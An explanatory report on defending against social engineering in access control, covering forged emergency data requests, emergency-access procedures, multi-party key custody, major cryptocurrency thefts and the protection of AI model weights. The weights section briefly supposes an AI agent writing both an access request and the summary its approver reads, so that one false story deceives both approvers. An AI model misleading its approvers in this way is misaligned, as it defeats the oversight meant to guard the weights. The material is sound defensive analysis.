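In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a real government email account. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that notices to customers listed passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. Revolut said the fraud affected a limited number of customers, but it did not name the government agency. The stolen files could help an impostor pass remote identity checks elsewhere.

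Public counts of forged emergency requests are hard to find. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026, but those complaints concern fraud against the public, not data requests to companies.

### Checking an urgent request without ignoring a real one

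A company that refuses every emergency request will eventually refuse a genuine one, such as a request about a kidnapped child. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore asked companies to reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and suggested standardised digital signatures as one way to verify requests. A signature would show that a request was signed with a particular agency's key, but not that the emergency was real or that nobody had stolen the key.

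The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals use urgency to cut short a company's analysis of a request. In one example, the forgers claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. PayPal refused another forged request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The notice doesn't explain how PayPal recognized the forgery.

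The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored logos and for laws that don't match the sender's country, and to contact the sender and the originating authority if they become suspicious. Looking for such mistakes will probably become less useful, because language models can now produce the right legal wording for almost any country. Contacting the sender and the authority is better, but a reply to a hijacked mailbox reaches the criminal. As with password resets, it is safer to call back every time, on a number the company finds for itself. Police control rooms are open all night, so they are easier to reach at night than most other callers, although foreign forces may take longer.

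Another approach is to judge the sender's history. Krebs on Security (2022) describes Kodex, a service that rates police requesters on their past requests and flags first-time emergency requesters. This would have helped against an invented officer. It helps less when criminals take over the account of an officer with a long, honest record, and it also flags real officers the first time they send an emergency request.

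The European Union has gone further by changing how authorities send orders for data. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order online services in another to hand over data. The orders travel through a dedicated computer system called JUDEX, according to Agence Europe, so a company doesn't have to trust an email. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) says a judicial authority must issue or approve each order, on a standard form. In an emergency, police may order basic subscriber data first and seek that approval within 48 hours. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* gives the deadline for producing the data as ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

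Eight hours is plenty of time for a phone call. But Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in many member states on the day the rules took effect. Companies that still accept emailed requests remain exposed. The regulation also excludes financial services, so it may not help a company like Revolut.

### Alarm fatigue and night work

Few experiments have studied on-call engineers directly. The closest evidence comes from security teams and from hospitals, where staff also respond to alarms through the night.

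Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that turned out not to matter. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in a Californian hospital's intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. They also checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89 per cent were false.

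Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that those who had faced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders shown to 112 primary-care clinicians and found that clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they received during a patient's visit.

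Security analysts describe similar conditions. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts said that most of their alarms had a harmless explanation, though the 99% in the title is an impression rather than a measurement. Vectra, which sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them.

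The evidence on night work is older and mostly concerns physical accidents. Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled studies of industrial shifts and estimated that the risk of accident or injury was about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. In a randomised trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2004), hospital interns made serious errors 36 per cent more often on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule without such long shifts.

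Many on-call engineers are asleep when the phone rings. Wertz and colleagues (2006) woke nine volunteers after a full night's sleep and gave them sums to do. The volunteers did worse in the first few minutes after waking than they did later, after 26 hours awake. The sample was very small, and adding numbers isn't the same as judging a stranger's story. Still, if the effect is real, an engineer who has just woken up should not be the only person deciding whether to grant access.

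The hospital results apply best to the alerts that emergency access sets off. If those alerts arrive every night and never matter, people will probably stop reading them. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a tired engineer will believe an impostor, because missing an alarm is a failure to act, whereas the deceived engineer does something they shouldn't. The nurses in Hofling's obedience experiment also worked the night shift, but he had no daytime group for comparison.

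### An emergency-access procedure, step by step

Suppose that payroll fails at 2 a.m. and Sam, the on-call engineer at Dana's company, needs administrator rights to repair it.

The procedure starts with Sam holding no such rights. The FBI's 2024 notice recommends "just-in-time" access, in which the company keeps administrator accounts disabled until someone needs one. Sam requests access to the payroll server only, for a set period. An attacker who stole Sam's ordinary login the previous week would still have to make the same request. The company also keeps a sealed emergency account, such as one that needs a hardware key locked in a safe, for the rare night when the sign-in system fails. Microsoft advises customers to have at least two emergency accounts and test them at least every 90 days.

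A second person then approves the request. The software should pick that person from the on-call rota, because an impostor who could choose the approver might choose an accomplice or another stolen account. The approver calls Sam on the number in the company directory and asks what has happened. If a supplier's technician wants access, Sam and the approver call the supplier on the number in the contract.

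Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out in the Google book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* that an approver needs enough context to judge a request and may find it hard to refuse a senior colleague. They suggest letting approvers raise concerns with a security team afterwards.

Before the rights take effect, Sam records a reason. "Fixing payroll" is too vague to check later. An incident number is more useful, because software can confirm that the incident exists and concerns the same server. The record should also show whether an AI agent wrote the request.

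The system also sends an alert that Sam can't suppress. It goes to the security team, the payroll system's owner, and Sam, in case someone else is using Sam's account. The alert has to come from a system separate from the payroll server, because an intruder with administrator rights on that server could switch off any alert it sends. The conversation that follows the alert needs a separate channel for the same reason. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some intruders had taken over response teams' internal channels, and that organisations with a separate channel already in place avoided being watched.

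Emergency access has to stay rare for these alerts to be meaningful. If engineers use it every week to restart the same stuck program, the company should build a tool that can restart that program and do nothing else.

Sam's rights expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, and an extension needs a new approval. Expiry must also close any open session. If Sam used the sealed account, the company replaces the account's credentials and seals it again. None of this removes an account that an intruder created during the hour.

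The next day, a rested reviewer who took no part in the repair therefore compares the logs with Sam's stated reason, looks for new accounts and devices, and asks Sam whether the record is right. This review comes too late to prevent a theft, since Odido's attackers may have needed less than an hour. But it can find an intruder who planned to keep their access, and engineers are less likely to use emergency access for convenience if they know someone will read the log.

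### Does a second approver prolong outages?

Engineers reasonably object that the second person may be asleep while the service is down. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives five minutes as a typical response time for on-call staff on services that customers use directly. If a company has 20 emergencies a year and staff wait the full five minutes for an approver each time, that adds 100 minutes of downtime a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on how reliable the service has to be.

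| Availability target | Downtime allowed per year | Share used by waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 526 minutes | 19% |
| 99.95% | 263 minutes | 38% |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 190% |

Most repairs don't have to wait for approval. If they all did, the objection would be right for the most demanding services. While the approver wakes up, Sam can spend the first five minutes using read-only access to the logs to work out what is wrong. Sam can also restart a program or undo the latest update without approval, if the company has built tools that do nothing else. Only the less predictable repairs then need full administrator rights.

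Google's practice also makes a second person easier to find. The 2016 book assumes that a primary and a secondary engineer are always on call, and recommends splitting teams between distant time zones so that nobody works nights. An approver in another time zone would already be awake, which matters if people think as badly just after waking as Wertz's volunteers did.

Strict access controls can slow repairs during an outage. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, wrote that engineers had to go to the sites in person, and that the security procedures for getting in and working on the equipment took time. He still thought that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

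The other began at Google in 2012, when an internal password manager failed and could be restarted only with a smart card kept in a safe. According to *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, engineers in Australia couldn't open their safe because its combination was stored in the failed password manager, so they eventually used a power drill. A colleague in California had remembered the combination to another safe, but the card didn't seem to work because, as the team later discovered, it was in the reader the wrong way round.

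Google's engineers lost hours because their emergency access depended on the system that had failed and because they hadn't practised using it. Regular rehearsals would have exposed both problems, and would probably save more time than dropping the second approver, since waiting for approval wasn't the main cause of delay in either account.

Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* allows some access without an approver, through a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the normal authorisation system. The book restricts the mechanism to the team responsible for keeping the service running, sometimes only from particular secure rooms, and tells companies to monitor every use closely and test it regularly.

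Smaller companies need such an exception more than Google does. According to the 2016 book, one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on call without exhausting them, and Dana's freight company may have three. The company could let Sam go ahead alone if no approver answers within ten minutes. But an impostor can wait ten minutes too, so acting alone should require the hardware key from the safe. A caller can't get that key unless Sam fetches it, so the company should allow Sam to use it only for repairs Sam carries out personally, and never to let a caller in.

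## Custody of cryptographic keys

A company might let one employee repair its payroll system alone but require its largest transfers to be signed with a cryptographic key that several officers control together. Similar arrangements protect the internet's naming system, billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and the files that make up AI models. Shared control makes deceiving one officer much less dangerous, unless the same deception also works on the others.

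### Signing, encryption and hardware security modules

A cryptographic key is a long secret number. The holder of a signing key can sign any message, much as a passkey signs a login challenge, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An encryption key scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

A thief who copies a signing key can issue orders in the owner's name, and one who copies a decryption key can read everything it protects, including files stolen earlier. Because the owner still has the original key, they may not notice the theft.

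A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that generates a key and never releases it in readable form. At Dana's company, the payment system sends a transfer to the module, which signs it and returns only the signature. Many modules erase their keys if someone opens the case. To back up a key, the module encrypts it so that only another authorised module can decrypt it.

An intruder who takes over the payment system can't extract the key from the module, but may still be able to use it to sign a fraudulent transfer. The module can't distinguish fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones, so the company also has to control who can use it to sign.

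A hardware wallet, a small device that keeps cryptocurrency keys offline, also has to be genuine. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that thieves emptied more than 300 Ledger wallets that appear to have come through one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of the devices found an extra chip and antenna that sent the owners' secrets to the attacker.

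### How several people can share one key

A *k*-of-*n* rule lets any *k* of *n* holders act together, but no fewer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the company's five officers can send a transfer, so the company can still pay its bills when two are away.

One way to do this is to give each officer a separate key and have the receiving system count the signatures. Cryptocurrency companies call this a multisignature wallet. Another is to split a single key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a 2-of-*n* rule, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and therefore the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. For larger *k*, the method uses a curve that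 takes *k* points to determine.

Combining the shares creates a complete key that someone could steal at that moment. Some newer systems avoid this by letting each holder compute part of a signature from their share, without assembling the key. An organisation can also keep the whole key inside an HSM and give the holders smart cards that unlock the module, as the managers of the internet's root key do.

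### The root key ceremony

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures leads back to the root key. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* lists authenticating destination addresses and securing email among the things that depend on DNSSEC. Someone who misused the root key and could also intercept traffic might send people to false sites while every signature appeared valid.

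The root key is rarely used. Verisign, which maintains the top-level list of domains, signs that list with shorter-lived operational keys. The root key signs three months' worth of those operational keys at a time, at ceremonies that usually take place four times a year, according to *Key Signing Ceremonies* from IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers.

Seven Crypto Officers hold the credentials that activate the root key, and credentials from any three are enough, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The officers come from the wider internet community and are not IANA staff. Other people control the safes, and an administrator runs the ceremony. The staff control access to the equipment but can't activate it without the officers.

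CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes hardware security modules kept in locked safes inside locked rooms. The team takes out the modules and a laptop whose operating system is on a read-only disc, then follows a detailed script while witnesses initial the steps and note the times. Three officers activate a module, which signs the operational keys, and the team locks everything away again.

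Anyone can check much of this afterwards. For the August 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the proposed and annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, the signing log, a copy of the laptop's operating system and a certificate showing that critical parts of two old modules were destroyed. *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) also includes film of acceptance testing. IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live and admits a few observers in person. *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) advises them to read the draft script beforehand.

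The script makes an unexpected request easy to notice. Someone who wanted an extra signature would have to explain the departure from the script in front of witnesses and cameras. But small departures are normal. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer writes that a ceremony in 2025 was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. Witnesses have to judge whether an exception matters rather than stop the ceremony at the first one.

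The script can also be wrong. BTW Media points out that seven cardholders who rely on the same mistaken script don't make seven independent judgements. Publishing the script in advance gives outsiders a chance to find the mistake.

Nobody has publicly reported misuse of the root key since it came into service in 2010. The ceremony is probably part of the reason, but it protects a key that has to make only a few planned signatures a year. A cryptocurrency exchange that moves customers' money every day can't assemble officers and witnesses for each transfer.

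### The chance of deceiving enough holders

Suppose an attacker tries to deceive each of *n* holders and has the same chance *p* of succeeding with each, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving at least *k* of them is:

*F* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. For a 3-of-5 rule and a 5 per cent chance with each holder, the sum has three parts:

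- exactly three deceived: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113
- exactly four deceived: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.00003
- all five deceived: 0.05⁵, which is negligible.

The total is about 0.12 per cent, or roughly one attack in 860. A single holder would fail in one attack in 20.

Now suppose that all five officers read the transfer's details on the same website, and that the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of making it display a false transfer that deceives everyone. If *c* is the chance of such a shared failure, then:

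chance of failure = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*

For the 3-of-5 rule this gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times as high as before.

| Rule | Holders deceived independently | With a 1% chance of a shared false display |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 6% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 100 of 150 | Practically zero | 1.0% |

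Adding holders can't lower the company's risk below the 1 per cent chance of a false display, which all holders share. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 lowers the risk only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent, while halving the chance of a false display instead lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. Once a company has a handful of holders, making them more independent reduces risk more than adding others.

The percentages are invented. If the shared risk were below about 0.12 per cent, deceiving the officers one by one would be the greater danger under a 3-of-5 rule, and more holders would help. The largest cryptocurrency thefts suggest that shared risks are often much higher.

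### Ronin: nine keys and one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawals through its bridge to another blockchain required signatures from five of nine validators, computers that each held one key. In March 2022 attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked token, together worth more than $600 million at the time.

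Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that attackers used spear phishing to deceive a Sky Mavis employee and get into the company's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO's validator. The DAO, a separate organisation, had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission.

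A rule that requires signatures from five of nine keys protects much less when one company holds several of them. If nine independent holders have one key each, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaching each holder, the attacker gets five keys about 0.003 per cent of the time. If one company holds four of the keys, the attacker needs only that company and any one of the other five holders, a chance of about 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or 1.1 per cent. If the company can also obtain the fifth signature, the chance is 5 per cent, the same as with a single key.

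Nobody noticed the theft for six days, because Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The company then increased the number of validators to 11, with plans for 21 and eventually more than 100, and promised that withdrawals this large would need human involvement. More validators help only if separate organisations run them and none can sign for the others. Revoking old permissions takes less work and would have denied these attackers their fifth signature.

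### Bybit: a false display

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from an offline wallet, and thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit needed at least three signers to approve a transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to see what they were signing. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says a Safe developer had fallen for a social engineering attack earlier in the month of the hack. The attackers used the developer's access to alter the website only for certain Bybit wallets. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* that all the signers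 saw the correct destination address and web address.

The attackers misled all three people with one false page, as in the 1 per cent case above. This problem is more serious for key holders than for people who answer permission prompts, because a blockchain payment usually cannot be reversed.

Bybit (2025) stresses that two forensic firms found no sign of a breach in its own systems. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes one of the firms, Sygnia, saying the same. Bybit still bears some responsibility, because it chose to depend on a single display. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device. Such a check is difficult because these devices have often shown complex transactions as strings of characters that few people can interpret.

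The Wilson Center recommends simulating a transaction before signing it, checking its raw data outside the website, and delaying large withdrawals. The simulation has to run on a different system from the website, since an altered website could show an altered result. A delay works only if somebody uses the time to check the transaction. It also has to cover transfers of wallet control, because NCC Group found that Bybit's signers had handed over control of the wallet, and a rule that delayed only large payments might have let that request through.

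If three signers used three unrelated displays, each with a 1 per cent chance of being false, all three would be false about once in a million attempts. But displays that look separate may depend on the same supplier or software.

### Chainflip and Drift: two thefts in 2026

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had far more key holders than Bybit. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that 100 of its 150 validators had to sign and that it replaced the key every three days. On 21 November 2026 an attacker still took about $12.6 million, almost everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

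Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The validators all used the same third-party networking software, which had a flaw. The attacker appears to have used that flaw to copy key shares from enough machines to sign without the network's consent. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered as a new validator, so replacing the key every three days didn't help.

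The attacker did not have to deceive any operator, and Chainflip is still investigating. Even so, this is the clearest test in 2026 of whether spreading key shares across many machines can make up for a lack of independence between them. If each machine had a separate 5 per cent chance of being breached, an attacker would practically never breach the required 100 of 150, but one flaw exposed the shares on many machines at once.

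Chainflip's monitor issued an automated warning eight minutes after the first theft, but the warning went to a channel that nobody had to answer, because the monitor had raised false alarms during testing. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning. Even an immediate response might not have saved that vault, because new keys took about 41 minutes to come into use once a team member raised the alarm. A rule that automatically paused withdrawals after one vault lost most of its money could have protected the other.

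The theft from Drift, a trading platform, on 1 April 2026 involved much more deception. Drift (2026) describes people who posed as a trading firm and met Drift's contributors in person at conferences in several countries over six months. They had convincing professional histories and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Two contributors may have run malicious software that the group gave them.

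A five-member Security Council controlled the Drift platform. BlockSec (2026) reports that the attacker got two of the five members to approve harmful transactions in advance, which was enough. Such approvals normally expire quickly, but these used a feature that kept them valid, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the transactions ran weeks later. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift describing a rapid takeover of the council's administrative powers. As at Bybit, the signatures gave the attacker control, which the attacker then used to take the money. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put the loss at $295 million.

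It remains unclear how the attackers obtained the two approvals. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, suggested phishing or misleading requests, while Drift's later account points towards compromised devices. Both explanations could be true, since malicious software on a signer's computer could also have falsified what the signer saw. Drift first suspected one North Korean group, with medium to high confidence, but said in June that Mandiant had attributed the theft to another, UNC6862, which has ties to other North Korean groups.

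A patient attacker can raise the chance of deceiving each holder far above 5 per cent. If six months of friendship raised it to 30 per cent, a 2-of-5 rule would fail 47 per cent of the time and a 3-of-5 rule 16 per cent. The same group cultivated several Drift contributors, so one false identity could deceive more than one of them. Key holders who work for different organisations and don't share business contacts would be harder to deceive together. Approvals that expire within minutes or hours would also help, because the attacker would have to gather all the signatures in that time.

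### Custody of AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Encryption protects stored weights, but the many chips that run the model have to be able to read them, whereas a signing key can stay inside a hardware security module (HSM) for its whole life. A developer therefore has to control who can reach working copies of the weights as well as who holds the decryption key.

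RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines each level by the attackers that the defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
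| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND recommended storing model weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them. It judged that companies would need government help to reach security level 5.

Anthropic announced stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 security controls, one of which required two-party authorisation, a form of dual control, for access to the model's weights. Anthropic did not intend the safeguards to stop states that targeted it specifically, or the most sophisticated insiders.

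Two-party authorisation is a 2-of-*n* rule, so, like other such rules, it is weaker when one false story can deceive everyone whose approval is needed. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of deceiving each of two particular people separately, the attacker deceives both 0.25 per cent of the time. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single false story deceives both, the total rises to about 1.2 per cent. An approver who reads only the requester's explanation is likely to share the requester's mistake. The same could happen if an AI agent wrote both the request and the summary that the approver read. An approver can reduce this risk by inspecting the systems involved and finding out independently why the work needs the weights.

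Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. The limit slows the theft even if both approvers believe a false story, as long as the same approval can't also remove the limit, but someone still has to be watching during those nine days to stop it.

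Other developers have described similar measures. In June 2024 OpenAI said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend protection for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish frameworks that cover how they secure unreleased model weights against outsiders and insiders, though they may leave out details that would weaken their security.

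Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements list the controls but not how many people can approve access or how often they refuse it. IANA publishes film of its key ceremonies, but a company whose staff use model weights every day would be unwise to do the same, since the film would show attackers whom to approach. An independent auditor could instead test the approvers in private and publish only the results.

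### When too few holders can act

A stricter rule makes theft harder but also raises the chance that the rightful owners can't use the key. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given day and, as before, a 5 per cent chance of being deceived, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule | Enough holders deceived | Too few available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
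| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Practically zero | 41% |

Requiring every holder to take part gives the best protection against deception but by far the worst availability. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 on both, so a few extra holders are worthwhile if they are independent. A single event can also make several holders unavailable at once, such as a flight that carries three of the five officers.

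A transfer can wait until an officer returns from holiday, but a lost key may permanently block access to whatever it protects. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to abandon the result of its election because decrypting it required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs. The association chose a 2-of-3 rule for the repeat election.

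QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange, is a poor example, though people cite it more often. Its founder, who died in 2018, was supposedly the only person able to open its wallets, but Ontario's securities regulator found in 2020 that he had lost most of the missing money through fraudulent trading.

The root key's custodians have faced both kinds of problem. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days. That April the pandemic kept Crypto Officers from travelling, so some sent staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched the ceremony by video. This kept the system working but temporarily gave staff more control than the rules intended. The team also signed enough operational keys to last several extra months, which reduced the need to repeat the exception.

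Every recovery method is another way to obtain the key. If Dana's company keeps a complete backup in the finance director's drawer, an attacker needs to deceive only the finance director, whatever rule the officers follow. The root key's custodians require more people for recovery than for ordinary use. Three of seven officers can sign, but restoring certain master material takes five of seven share holders. The company could likewise let three of its five officers send a transfer but require four to restore the key from a backup. It should rehearse that recovery every year, and replace any officer who has left or lost a share while enough others can still act.

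## Rules for operators and how they are tested

A company can make a rule that restoring a key requires four officers, or that a password reset requires a call-back. The rule protects the company only if people follow it when someone persuasive asks for an exception.

### Checks that the operator cannot waive

In 2007 government auditors phoned 102 people who worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and claimed to be from technical support. CBS News' *Official* reports that 61 of them agreed to give their user name and temporarily change their password to one the caller suggested. This broke the agency's security rules, but the computer system didn't enforce them, so the caller only had to persuade one person.

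A rule is stronger if the operator cannot set it aside. Choice Escrow, a small American firm that handled money for property sales, turned down its bank's offer of dual control, which required two people to approve each transfer, because it often had only one person in the office. In March 2010 thieves used an employee's login to send $440,000 abroad, and in 2014 a US appeals court ruled that the firm had to bear the loss. Two people might also have missed the fraud, but dual control gave the firm no protection because the firm was free to decline it and did.

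Finance departments use call-backs for much the same reason as help desks. When an email asks them to pay a supplier into a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file. Some insurers cover this kind of fraud only if the employee made the call, which gives the employee a good reason to insist on it when a boss is impatient. In 2024, companies and individuals reported $2.77 billion in business email fraud losses to the FBI. That total doesn't show how well call-backs work, because it leaves out the frauds they stopped and doesn't separate victims who called from those who didn't.

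*Domijn* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from test calls to companies that register internet domain names. Researchers phoned the companies' help desks knowing only a domain and its owner's name, and tried to get into the owner's account. None of the attempts succeeded. The paper recommends that help desks ring the number on file, email the known address or post new login details to the registered address, because the real owner would then notice the attempt. The researchers weren't trying to be as persuasive as possible, so a determined criminal might do better.

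The requester must not choose the channel used to verify the request. *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015) describes interviews held after an earlier set of tests. Staff said they had trusted a caller because the call came from an internal phone. Some had doubts about sharing the information and asked the caller whether it would cause a problem.

Aviation accidents show that a check can fail even when people perform it. In a challenge-and-response checklist, one pilot reads out an item and another looks at the control and answers with its setting. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift, and 156 people died. Investigators found that the crew had not run the checklist that would have caught the mistake. A year later, a Delta crew in Dallas did run the checklist,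 and the cockpit recorder captured the correct answer for the flaps. The flaps were not extended, and 14 people died.

A help-desk worker can tick a box marked "called back" out of habit, without making the call. The reset software can instead require a code that it sends to the account holder's phone number on record, so the worker has to get the code from the account holder. An attacker might still phone the account holder and talk them into revealing the code, so the message containing it should say plainly that the code approves a reset of their account.

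### Time to check and freedom to refuse

Operators can't finish a ten-minute check if they have to answer in two minutes. To give banks more time for checks, British law has let them hold a payment for up to four working days since October 2024 if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need to contact the customer or someone else. Help desk workers rarely need days, but they need the same permission to leave a request unfinished. Deferring the request was enough to protect 48 people in Figueiredo's experiment.

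Workers also need to know that they won't suffer for refusing. Hofling's nurses had a rule against telephoned orders, but refusing one annoyed the doctors. A company can promise not to penalize anyone for following the procedure, even if the caller was a real director who missed a flight. Workers will believe the promise only if the company keeps it the first time a director complains.

American aviation rules similarly protect people who report their own mistakes. Under a scheme that NASA has run since 1976, the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The scheme has received well over a million reports, which shows that people will report when it is safe to, but the total doesn't measure how many accidents the reports have prevented.

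Only 8 of the 102 people called in the 2007 IRS test contacted the auditors or the agency's security staff to check the call. Even a small chance that someone reports a failed call greatly limits an attacker who calls one person at a time, so a company loses a lot of protection when workers refuse a caller without reporting the call.

Reports also help after a fraud has succeeded. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze $538 million of the $758 million at stake in its cases, or 71 per cent. Those cases probably reached the team unusually quickly, so a typical victim can expect a smaller share to be frozen.

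### Speed targets, senior staff and locked-out users

The main conflict, as Wes (2026) describes it in *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker*, is that slowing down every request hurts a company's work, but rewarding workers only for closing requests quickly may let a convincing caller gain lasting access. This is a security blogger's opinion, not a measurement.

The conflict is small if only a few requests need the slow check. If one call in 20 needs a five-minute call-back, the average call becomes 15 seconds longer, but the worker will still miss the target on that one call. Leaving such calls out of the target, as McWalters recommends, would have almost no downside if they are this rare.

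Senior staff are harder to refuse, because they can demand an exception and later decide someone's promotion. In January 2016 FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost about €50 million after someone posing as its chief executive emailed an employee to ask for money for a supposed acquisition. The company later dismissed both its finance chief and its real chief executive. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. A better-informed impostor might have known the answer, but the executive was willing to question an apparent superior.

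Executives have a fair complaint about slow checks, since an hour without access may cost the company more when an executive is locked out. The company can make their check faster without weakening it. For example, each executive could register two assistants in advance, either of whom the desk can reach at any time. The chief executive should also tell staff, before anything goes wrong, to verify calls from the chief executive by calling back.

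The biggest drawback of the identity check may be that some honest users can't pass it. Few published figures show what the check costs. Vendors often quote the research firm Forrester's estimate that a password reset costs about $70 in help-desk labour, but that figure is years old and doesn't separate the identity check from the rest of the work.

Suppose a company handles 1,000 resets a year, each call-back takes five minutes, and 5 per cent of callers have no usable second contact and lose four hours of work:

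- call-backs take 1,000 × 5 minutes, or about 83 hours
- lockouts take 50 × 4 hours, or 200 hours.

At $30 an hour, the calls cost about $2,500 and the lockouts about $6,000. Under these assumptions, the company would save more by getting every employee to register a second contact than by making the calls faster. Having a second contact for everyone would also remove the most sympathetic reason for an exception.

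### What authorised test calls find

Organisations can test their rules by having someone place false calls to operators. A senior manager authorises the test in writing and sets its limits, including which teams the tester may call and when the tester must stop. The tester records what each operator did, and the organisation reverses any change the operator made and tells them afterwards that the call was a test. Using a test account avoids putting a real employee's account at risk.

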